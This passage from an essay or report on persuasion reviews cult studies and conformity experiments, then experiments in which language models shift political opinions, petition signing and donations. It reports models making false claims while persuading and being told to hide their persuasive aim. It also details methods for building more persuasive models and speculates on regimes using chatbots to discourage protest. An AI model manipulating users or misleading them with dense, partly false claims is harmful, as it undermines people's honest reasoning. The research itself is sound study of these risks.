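Supporters replied that the board had rejected one report, not a whole field of research. The memo also said that the board lacked enough information to take a position on the issue. Some supporters added that the report was only a draft. A letter published as the American Psychological Association's *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing* (1986) shows that the association was waiting for a clean copy with complete references, but the later memo's subject line calls the version the board received the "Final Report".

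The supporters are right that the board found the report badly argued without showing that its conclusion was false. The memo still leaves the theory without the association's support, and the figures on joining and leaving are better evidence against irresistible brainwashing than any committee's decision.

Both sides had interests in the outcome, and scholars on each side testified in court. Some sociologists, including Barker, defended attending conferences that the Unification Church paid for, while some anti-cult campaigners took part in illegal deprogramming. The public was not neutral either. Barker describes a 1979 survey in Washington that included a made-up cult in a list of religious movements. One respondent in ten claimed to have heard of it, and more than a quarter disapproved of it.

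### What happens when a prophecy fails

If cult members can't bear to admit they were wrong, evidence against their leader might make them more loyal. The best-known support for this idea is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. By the psychologists' account, the group had made little effort to win converts beforehand, but began to seek them eagerly after the flood didn't come.

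In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compared this account with the researchers' notes, which had recently become available. The notes describe Martin's followers working hard to convert teenagers before the predicted date. One follower, the physician Charles Laughead, had already announced the prophecy in a magazine. After it failed, Martin recanted and the group dissolved.

The notes also show that the researchers influenced the group they were studying. Martin believed that Riecken, who was posing as a follower, had a high spiritual rank. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken told Laughead that he was losing faith and begged for help. Laughead answered with a speech about refusing to doubt. Riecken then announced that his doubts were gone, and only after that did Martin write the message saying that the group's goodness had prevented the flood.

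Kelly cites several studies of other groups in which a failed prophecy reduced either belief or efforts to find converts. He also points out that groups that survive such a failure are easier for researchers to find than groups that break up. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025), a blog post, quotes a news report saying that not everyone thinks Kelly's findings completely overturn the older work. People may still explain away unwelcome facts in other situations, but this case is no longer good evidence that they do.

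Kelly's evidence contains one sign of how commitment can keep a person believing. Laughead, who had just lost his job for promoting the prophecy, told Riecken, "I've cut every bridge," and said he couldn't risk doubting. He was responding to a plea from Riecken, a researcher, so his words may not show what he would have said to a real believer.

### Why members do not revolt

Members who lose faith usually leave rather than try to overthrow the leader. This helps the leader, because if 60 of 100 new members leave within two years, the remaining 40 may rarely meet anyone who openly disagrees.

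The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s how much a unanimous group can sway a person's answers. A student sat with several other people and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and in some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Students judging alone almost never made a mistake, but those in the group went along with the unanimous wrong answer about a third of the time.

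When one of the others gave the right answer, the students' error rate fell to between 5% and 10%. An ally who disagreed with the majority but was also wrong helped too, probably by showing that a person could disagree, since he provided no useful information about the lines. In another version, the ally joined the majority partway through, and the students' errors rose again.

Many later experiments have confirmed the basic result. Rod Bond's 2005 review of 125 studies found a large average effect. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader (2023) again found that people went along with the group about a third of the time, and a quarter of the time when paid for correct answers. The group could also sway people's stated political opinions.

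However, most answers in Asch's experiment were correct even when everyone else was wrong. Some students who went along with the group said afterwards that they had known the group was wrong. This is preference falsification, though the students had very little at stake.

In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter ordered each participant to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks each time the man answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one standard version, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to the highest level. In another, the participant worked beside two supposed fellow volunteers, who refused one after the other to go on, and only 4 of 40 participants (10%) continued to the highest level.

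Milgram's obedience figures warrant more caution than Asch's conformity figures. Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry (2014) found that 43.6% of the 740 participants across 21 versions of the experiment obeyed fully, so the 65% in his best-known version was not typical. Perry also found in Milgram's archives that many participants had doubted whether the shocks were real, and anyone who realised they were fake had no reason to stop.

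Jerry Burger's 2009 replication also casts some doubt on the power of a single dissenter. For ethical reasons, he stopped everyone when the actor first demanded to be let out. In the basic version, 70% of participants were ready to continue, close to Milgram's result. When another supposed volunteer refused early on, 63% were still ready to continue, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One refusal may be too few, or it may have come too early, before the actor had protested much. With only 30 to 40 people in each version, Burger could also have missed a moderate effect.

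Together, the experiments suggest that a high-control group's other methods may work because dissenters are isolated from one another. A member with a doubt needs someone to tell her it is reasonable. If all her friends are members, and members report one another's doubts, each may privately disagree with the group without finding out that the others do too.

Galanter's workshops provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. People who joined the church had weaker personal ties outside it than people who dropped out late in the sequence, although both groups accepted its beliefs to the same degree and felt equally close to its members. The late dropouts may have had friends who talked them out of joining, or they may have had more to lose. Lonely people may also be more eager to join a close group, just as some become strongly attached to a chatbot. No study has randomly assigned people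 to lose their friends, so the effect of isolation itself remains uncertain.

Isolation does not explain everything that people attribute to mind control either. In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their jungle settlement in Guyana, most of them from cyanide. Some of the dead had not chosen to die, although many people saw the deaths as proof that a leader could persuade his followers to do anything. Barker notes that nearly 300 of the dead were under 17 and that the babies died first, from poison squirted into their mouths. Several people died of gunshot wounds as they tried to escape.

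### From a sect to a society

About nine in ten people at the church workshops did not join, even though they had agreed to come. A government can't choose its citizens as a sect chooses its recruits, so it also has to deal with people who would have refused the invitation.

It does have the advantage of being able to teach children for years, and the Chinese and German school studies suggest that this can have some effect. But even growing up inside a group may not keep people in it if they can leave. Barker found that a large majority of the first Unificationists born into the church later left it.

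A high drop-out rate is also much more dangerous for a government than for a sect. A sect that keeps 4% of its guests can grow by inviting more, and the other 96% are no threat to it. Citizens who stop believing in their government usually stay in the country, where they might join a protest. A government can let them emigrate, as some of Chen and Yang's students planned to do, but then it loses their work and taxes.

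Mao's government tried thought reform on a whole society, in universities, offices, prisons and peasant organisations. Lifton found that force was more prominent in the prisons and moral appeals elsewhere, but he had difficulty separating the two. His interviews with 15 Chinese people can't show how many people the programme convinced. A student who denounced his father at a public meeting may have believed what he said, or may have been afraid after seeing what happened to students who refused.

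The method most likely to work on a large scale is stopping people from trusting one another, which Schein saw in the Korean camps. A government with enough informers can make it dangerous to complain to a colleague, even if it can't cut millions of people off from their families.

Asch's results suggest that such a government has a reason to silence even a critic with no followers, because hearing him may make others more willing to speak. But nobody punished the ally in Asch's experiment. If police had arrested him in front of the student, the student might well have agreed with the majority in the next round.

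## Controlled experiments on language models and political attitudes

At its workshops, the Unification Church tried never to leave a guest alone, which took a lot of hosts. Governments can't send a host to every citizen, so they have mostly relied on broadcasts and schoolbooks, which give everyone the same message and can't answer an objection. A language model can talk to millions of people separately and reply to what each of them says. Researchers have tested how much these conversations change political opinions, mostly in democracies, where participants can answer honestly without much risk.

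### How the experiments work

Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. A participant rates how much she agrees with a political statement, from 0 to 100. The statement might be that the government should build more nuclear power stations.
2. A computer assigns her at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. In the treatment group, she exchanges typed messages with a language model that has instructions to persuade her. In the control group, she talks to a model about something neutral, or has no conversation.
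4. She rates the statement again.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 48, the treatment group ends at 60, and the control group ends at 50. The effect is 10 points. The control group's 2-point rise might come from answering the same question twice, so the researchers don't credit it to the model.

In an early study, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) tested single articles written by the language model GPT-3. According to Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), about a quarter of people agreed with claims from real propaganda campaigns without reading any propaganda, compared with 43% after reading GPT-3's articles and 47% after reading the human originals. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with a model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Later researchers have used far larger samples and more capable models to find out what makes a model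 persuasive and whether it can persuade better than skilled people.

### Model size, training and tactics

In the largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political statements. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

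Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word text by GPT-4.5, one of the most advanced models at the time, moved readers by 6.9 points, while a conversation with the same model moved people by about 10.5 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but it was a much smaller study.

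Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. *Post-training*, the further training a developer does after a model has learned to predict text, could matter more. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, although the two were thought to be the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with a hundred times more computation would add only 3.2 points.

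They also tried to train models specifically to persuade, and the more successful method worked like this:

1. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a given reply would change the person's opinion.
2. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
3. The second model chose the reply with the highest predicted effect, and the participant saw only that one.

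The method added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it. With it, a version of Llama small enough to run on a good laptop was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So neither a government nor a banned opposition party would need its own leading AI company to get a persuasive model. The method added only about 0.6 points to the best commercial models. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations added almost nothing.

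The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use one of eight tactics, chosen at random. Some came from research on human persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's values did worse than this simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging. These tactics may still work when people use them, since a story about a sick relative, for example, may not move anyone when a program tells it.

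### Arguments tailored to the person

Tailoring arguments to each citizen, a common fear about AI, made models only slightly more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues tested it in three ways. They gave models each participant's initial rating and their reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and used those details to choose between possible replies. On average, tailoring added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point.

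Smaller experiments had already produced similar results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 information about each reader and found that its tailored messages worked no better than its generic ones. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailoring. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write to 4,955 Americans in the style of a Democrat or a Republican. Overall, readers were no more persuaded by a model imitating their own side than by one imitating nobody. Poor imitation may explain this, since readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time.

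These results support Molly Roberts' doubts about targeted propaganda, but only for the kind of targeting the researchers tried. A model given only a man's age and party may have little basis for tailoring a message to him. A year of his private messages might reveal that he is in debt and afraid of losing his job, but an ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers use that information. The results also concern what to say to a person rather than which person to approach, and the choice of person mattered more in Granovetter's crowd.

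### Persuasive models and false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues counted 466,769 fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations and had a model with web search rate their accuracy. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers.

The most persuasive settings usually produced less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The training method that chose between replies also lowered accuracy, but by only about 2 percentage points.

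False claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, false claims also gave no extra advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes probably runs out of good ones and starts to guess. In that case, the false claims are careless rather than deliberate and may not count as deception in the strict sense, though they still mislead people who believe them.

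Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift attitudes by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement. Someone in the second group who would otherwise have ended at 30 would end at about 56, past the midpoint. The models made about 22 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

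### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

People may change their opinion on rail fares more easily than their choice of president. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI dialogues could change voters' opinions of candidates, in experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that brief chats with a model moved potential voters in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less.

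This differs from what Peisakhin and Rozenas found in Ukraine, where people who disliked Russia reacted against its television channels. A viewer in Kyiv knew that the channel served a hostile government, while a chatbot in an experiment serves nobody in particular. The chatbot also responds to the voter's objections and probably doesn't insult her. But according to Nature Asia (2025), the voters knew that the model would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how the results would apply to a real campaign. In a real campaign, some people might be more open to persuasion if they didn't know, and many others would end the chat.

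Facts and evidence, for instance about policy, again worked better than arguments about the candidates' personalities. The models sometimes made inaccurate claims, even though they were told to be truthful. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for their opponents, as Nature Asia also reports. In a commentary on the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". A government could create such an imbalance on purpose by controlling a model's training data, and the model's operator could still truthfully say that he had instructed it to be honest.

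It is also uncertain whether chatbots persuade better than ordinary campaign material. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, writes that they often beat traditional methods such as television advertisements. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, randomly assigned people to watch a 30- to 60-second campaign video or talk to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the effects were practically the same. A campaign that has only a minute of a voter's time would presumably do better with the video.

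### AI against debaters and canvassers

A model could replace human propagandists even if it were no more persuasive, because it is much cheaper. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether models are more persuasive by paying people to compete against them. The first three experiments concerned opinions on ten UK policies. The participants whom the people and models tried to persuade earned about £12 an hour and were not told whether they were talking to a person or a program. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. All the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to provide information, the tactic that had worked best in 2025.

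The human persuaders came from four groups:

- ordinary members of the public;
- members of the public who had won a four-round online persuasion tournament;
- elite debaters who had competed at world championship level;
- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

The researchers tried to give the experts a fair chance. The debaters practised on real participants for about an hour and a half. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare on the issues. Experts could also win bonuses of up to £1,000.

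The models were still 8.2 points more persuasive than ordinary people, 4.6 points more than the elite debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers, who moved people by 6.9 points. No individual human did better than the AI average, and people within a group differed surprisingly little. However, the experts were typing to strangers, and they couldn't use prepared answers because copying and pasting was impossible. A preacher speaking to his own congregation has advantages that the experts lacked in this experiment.

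In the second experiment, elite debaters were coached with a program that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The researchers also tested an AI that had to keep its messages about as short as a debater's and take about as long to reply.

Holding a model to a certain length turned out to be difficult, because some models kept writing more than they should and others less. The researchers therefore changed the requested length every day, using the formula

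$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

where

- $\ell_t$ is the message length they requested on day $t$;
- $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length;
- $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average length so far;
- $p_t$ is the share of the planned conversations already completed.

If the debaters averaged 51 words and the model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, the researchers would ask the model for (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6, or 45 words, in the remaining conversations so that the two averages would match by the end.

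The table shows how far each group fell behind the unrestricted AI in the same experiment. The debaters' gap is larger here than the 4.6 points above because this comparison leaves out AI conversations from the other experiments.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
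| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The AI kept its lead over coached debaters, but lost it when limited to a human debater's message length and speed. Its advantage therefore seems to come from delivering a page of argument in the time a person needs to type two or three sentences, rather than from a secret method of persuasion.

The models in this study moved people by about 13 or 14 points, compared with 11.8 for the best commercial model in the 2025 experiments. The difference doesn't show that models became much more persuasive, because the issues and control groups differed and every model in 2026 had the most effective instructions.

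### Claim density

*Claim density* is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, whether or not they are true. "Rail fares rose by 5% last year" counts even if the real figure was 3%, but "Rail fares are too high" doesn't, because it is an opinion.

The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of humans and models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that differences in claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they no longer found a clear difference between AI and humans. Density also helped explain why some humans persuaded more than others. Participants' ratings fit this account. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their enjoyment and their sense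 of being understood by only about half as much.

Extra claims seem to bring diminishing returns. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the unrestricted AI, which made 25 more claims than the slowed AI, should have been 7.5 points more persuasive, but the difference was only 4.2 points. If doubling the number of claims always has the same effect, as the 2026 analysis assumes, a model would need well over 100 claims per conversation to gain another 4 points, and few people would read them all.

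The evidence that making more claims causes more persuasion is correlational. The researchers randomly assigned people to a fast AI or a slow one, so speed and length together clearly matter, but they didn't vary the number of claims on its own. A long, instant reply may seem more authoritative whatever it says, or leave the reader less time to think of objections. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is some evidence against the idea that length alone explains the effect. A cleaner experiment would compare two replies of equal length and speed, one with three claims and one with twelve.

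Even if claims are the cause, they could work in several ways. Each fact may add a little weight to the case, as it would for someone reasoning carefully. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. Both are compatible with rational persuasion if the claims are true. Or the reader may not assess the claims at all, and may conclude that a side with so many facts must be right. A persuader who relied on that would be bypassing the reader's reasoning, which is closer to manipulation. The experiments can't show which of these happens.

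Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion.

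Readers often can't tell when a model's claim is false. A model might defend a sugar tax by falsely claiming that a similar tax in Portugal cut soft drink sales by 23%. Few readers know the real figure, so they won't notice the error. The claim also appears among several others, most of them probably correct, and the model produces another page of argument as soon as the reader replies. Nobody in the conversation has a reason to point out the mistake. People judge claims better when they can compare them with their own lives. A citizen who queues for bread every morning won't believe that the shops are full, but she might believe that the queues are longer abroad.

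### How long the change lasts

Persuasion is more useful to a ruler if it lasts. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

In the follow-up to the 2026 experiments, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the researchers hadn't registered a plan for the follow-up in advance.

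Most of the persuasion had therefore worn off, but not at a steady rate. If it had kept shrinking by 60% a month, as the one-month result might suggest, nothing measurable would have remained after ten months. It seems more likely that people soon forget most of a conversation and keep a small part of it, though the two studies used different models and issues. A change that lasts for months also makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

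The effect of a single conversation may last longer than that of the newspaper propaganda Carter and Carter studied, but it too would need renewing. That may be easier for whoever controls a chatbot people use every day than for a newspaper editor, whose readers can skip an article. Nobody yet knows whether further conversations would add to the effect or bore people, because the follow-up measured the remaining effect of earlier conversations without adding new ones.

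### Telling people that a machine wrote it

Labeling AI-written messages might protect people if they distrust arguments from machines. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Everyone read an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

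The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no clear difference. Readers who knew that an AI had written the message changed their minds about as much as those who saw no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points either way. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain this result. Older readers were less persuaded when the label named an AI than when it named a human.

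Other studies have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI. But people may rate a message poorly and still be persuaded by it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views changed. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarises a health study with 554 participants that did measure beliefs. Talking to a model weakened belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and the effect was larger among people who thought they were talking to a human.

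Labels seem to work better on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labeling AI-generated images somewhat reduced people's belief in the claims the images implied. A picture of a burning ballot box is evidence only if a camera took it, so learning that a program made it removes the reason to believe it. The strength of an argument about student athletes doesn't depend in the same way on who or what wrote it.

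Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their messages and described the AI as an expert, which probably made it more persuasive. They also chose issues on which few people had firm views. In a dictatorship, a more relevant label would say that the government runs the model. If Mercier is right that people are wary of self-interested speakers, that label might reduce persuasion a good deal more than one that says "AI", but a government would have good reason to leave it off.

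### From policy opinions to loyalty

All the participants in these experiments agreed to take part, most of them for money. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over humans held in 45 of 49 subgroups, so it doesn't depend on one kind of volunteer. But people who would never sign up for such a conversation may react differently or, more probably, never have one. Chen and Yang's students in Beijing ignored foreign news until someone paid them to look at it. A government might find it just as hard to get discontented citizens to spend 14 minutes discussing its achievements with a chatbot.

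Reach can matter more than persuasiveness. If a chatbot moves everyone who talks politics with it by 10 points, but only 1% of the population does so, average opinion moves by 0.1 points. A television programme that moves its viewers by half a point and reaches 60% of the population moves the average by 0.3 points. The chatbot would catch up if it raised politics unprompted with people who came for recipes or homework help, but the experiments didn't test this because their participants had come to discuss an issue.

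The participants also heard only one side. In a free election, as Jennifer Pan pointed out, rival parties would use the same tools, so in this respect the experiments are a better guide to a country that permits only one chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even where both sides can use the best models, the companies that supply them could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions a model will argue for.

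The choice of issues probably made persuasion easier. For part of the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues picked policies with moderate public support, because opinions near 0 or 100 leave little room to measure change. That is sensible in an experiment, but a man whose brother is in prison for criticising the president doesn't have a moderate opinion on whether the president should stay. He also has friends who share his view and whom he will still have after the conversation ends. Galanter's study of the church workshops suggests how much such ties may matter.

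Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues compared messages by GPT-4 with messages by professional political consultants. The topic closest to a regime's legitimacy was whether American elections are rigged. GPT-4's ordinary messages were about 4 points more persuasive than the consultants' when both argued that elections are rigged, but no more persuasive when both argued that they are not. This is only one comparison, and the consultants may have had less practice arguing that elections are rigged. But it suggests that a model may be at least as useful for undermining trust in a government as for building it.

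The researchers asked participants what they thought of a policy or a candidate, but not how many of their neighbours they thought would agree. Even a large change in these opinions would therefore be evidence about whether a model can make citizens content, not whether it can discourage them from rebelling. To discourage a citizen, a model could try to convince her that nobody else will join a protest, which she would find hard to check.

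## Controlled experiments on language models and political or charitable action

A chatbot may change people's opinions without changing what they do. In Chen and Yang's study, students in Beijing trusted their government less after reading foreign news, but were no more likely to protest. Rebellion requires action, so experiments that measure only opinions leave out what matters most to a ruler. A few researchers have used petitions, donations and plans to vote to measure what people do, or say they will do, after talking to a model.

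### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once. Each experiment used eight real petitions by British campaign groups, including calls for proportional representation, for lifting the ban on work for asylum seekers and for ending the suffering of mother pigs. Another petition, by the civil liberties group Liberty, opposed facial recognition, so signing it was a small act of resistance to surveillance.

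A typical session went like this:

1. A participant rated her support for one of the petitions, and for the group behind it, on seven-point scales.
2. She chatted with a model for about seven minutes. In the treatment group, the model had instructions to persuade her to sign without revealing that this was its aim. In the control group, it discussed a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.
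3. She rated the petition and the group again.
4. The researchers asked whether she wanted to sign. If she did, she could open a petition page, enter her name and email address, agree to receive updates and click to sign.

The researchers counted only people who finished every step. Some may have signed to please the researchers, but giving a campaign group their real name is a bigger commitment than moving a slider.

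In the first experiment, with 8,000 people in September 2025, the conversation raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 pp. It had less effect on acts that took more money or effort. Participants could donate part of a bonus of between £0.50 and £4, and those who had talked to the persuading model gave about 8 pence more. Participants could also raise up to £3 for the group by clicking the screen up to 100 times, which was tedious, and those who had talked to the model made only 2.3 more clicks. If the petition on child poverty is excluded, that difference could be due to chance. But when participants could send the money they had raised to another charity instead, which took no extra money or effort, those who had talked to the model were 11.3 pp more likely to leave it with the original group.

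The researchers told the models to get a signature, so many of the models may never have asked for money or clicks. That could explain why the models seemed to have less influence when acting required more of people.

The second experiment, with 9,950 people in March 2026, used newer models and compared eight strategies:

- *Emotional activation:* describing suffering and injustice vividly.
- *Implementation intentions:* helping the person plan exactly when, where and how she will act.
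- *Identity labelling:* telling her that she is someone who acts on her values.
- *Commitment escalation:* getting her to agree to a shared value, then to an intention, then to a pledge.
- *Anticipated regret:* asking her to imagine how she would feel if she did nothing.
- *Facts about the issue:* giving evidence that the problem is serious.
- *Facts about impact:* giving evidence that one person's action makes a difference.
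- *Combined:* letting the model choose among all of these as the conversation develops.

Some of these resemble methods and arguments from earlier sections. Commitment escalation is a seven-minute version of the rising commitments at the Unification Church's workshops. Facts about impact counter the reasoning of Tullock's farmer, who stays home because he thinks his presence will change nothing.

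Every strategy increased petition signing, with effects ranging from 16.2 pp for facts about the issue to 23.7 pp for the combined approach. Making a plan (21.2 pp) and escalating commitments (20.6 pp) had the next largest effects. The average increase of 19.7 pp was higher than in the first experiment, but the models, strategies and some of the petitions had changed, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of them.

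Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed other randomized experiments on petition signing and found that many methods, including face-to-face canvassing, had smaller effects. Those experiments varied widely, and most people canvassers talk to aren't paid to listen.

### Why opinions and actions can come apart

In both experiments, the correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing could not be distinguished from zero. If the models got signatures by changing people's minds, the conditions that changed the most minds should also have produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions, each combining one of five models with one of three kinds of instruction, and the correlation across them was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

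The table compares two kinds of instruction from the first experiment, with changes in support given in standard deviations. A rise of 0.20 would make someone in the middle of the range of opinion more supportive than about 58% of people.

| Instruction to the model | Rise in support for the petition | Rise in signing |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts about the issue | 0.20 | 12 pp |
| Follow one of 200 randomly generated persuasion instructions | 0.07 | 13 pp |

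Facts had nearly three times the effect on opinion but gained no more signatures. In the second experiment, facts about the issue were again among the best ways to change opinions, but they ranked last at getting people to sign. Instructing a model to use facts produces the highest claim density, which predicted attitude change well in the experiments on policy opinions.

A conversation can change people's support for a petition without changing how many sign it, and vice versa. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 50 rate a petition at 6 out of 7 but haven't signed it, and the other 50 rate it at 3. A conversation full of facts moves every doubter from 3 to 4, which raises average support by half a point. Nobody signs, because a person at the midpoint of the scale has no strong reason to. A different conversation gets 15 of the supporters to sign on the spot, which raises the signing rate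 by 15 percentage points without changing anyone's rating.

The real data point in this direction. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while behaviour changed mostly among those who had. The researchers checked whether this was only because supporters had little room to raise their ratings, and concluded that it was not. Political scientists call getting sympathisers to act *mobilisation*, and it seems to require prompting more than argument.

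The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the first experiment compared only 15 conditions and the second only eight. The true correlation could be as high as about 0.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation to predict. Even so, the same conditions showed a strong relationship between how much participants said they had learned and how far their opinions moved (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but not between how much they said they had learned and signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

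The experiments also don't rule out that opinions affect behaviour. The correlations compare strategies, not people, and the people whom the models moved to sign mostly agreed already. A government whose chatbot made citizens genuinely content might therefore still prevent a revolt, by leaving the opposition with fewer sympathisers to mobilise. The experiments show only that we can't infer a model's effect on what people do from its effect on their opinions, such as the effects described in the previous section.

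### A chatbot against professional fundraisers

The study in which AI out-persuaded debaters and canvassers on policy also included a fourth experiment, on charitable donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from the British firm AppcoUK and chose Save the Children as the cause. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers had the same pay and prizes as in the policy experiment.

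The experiment compared canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had done best in the earlier experiments. It was instructed to use facts about impact, in this case what a donation to Save the Children achieves. Of the 2,888 participants, 1,528 talked to the model, 1,019 talked to a canvasser, and 341 had a neutral conversation with an AI. The persuasive conversations typically lasted ten minutes. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to keep and how much to give to the charity.

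Compared with the neutral conversation, the model raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the £1 bonus, or about 21 pence per person. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points, or about 7 pence. The 14.7-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of that lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers, while those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. A charity benefits from both, but people mostly either join a protest or stay at home, so the 6.0-point difference is the better guide to how much a model might add to what human organisers can do.

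It is less clear how the model persuaded people. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques they were asked about, including emotional appeals and identity labelling. The gap was largest for helping them plan how to act, although the model's instructions were to talk about impact. But people who have just decided to give money may rate everything about the conversation highly.

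In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. People who had talked to the model gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser (margin of error ±3.6 pence). The researchers could have missed a small lasting effect, especially as the control group was small to begin with, but most of the original effect had clearly gone.

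This result is disappointing for a charity that wants regular donors, but it would worry a ruler less. The participants who forgot the conversation had already given their money. Similarly, a citizen who stays home during an uprising can't undo that by changing her mind months later. Someone trying to stop a revolt needs the effect to last only until the crowd has gone home, but he has to reach people at the right time.

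### How far signing and giving resemble protest

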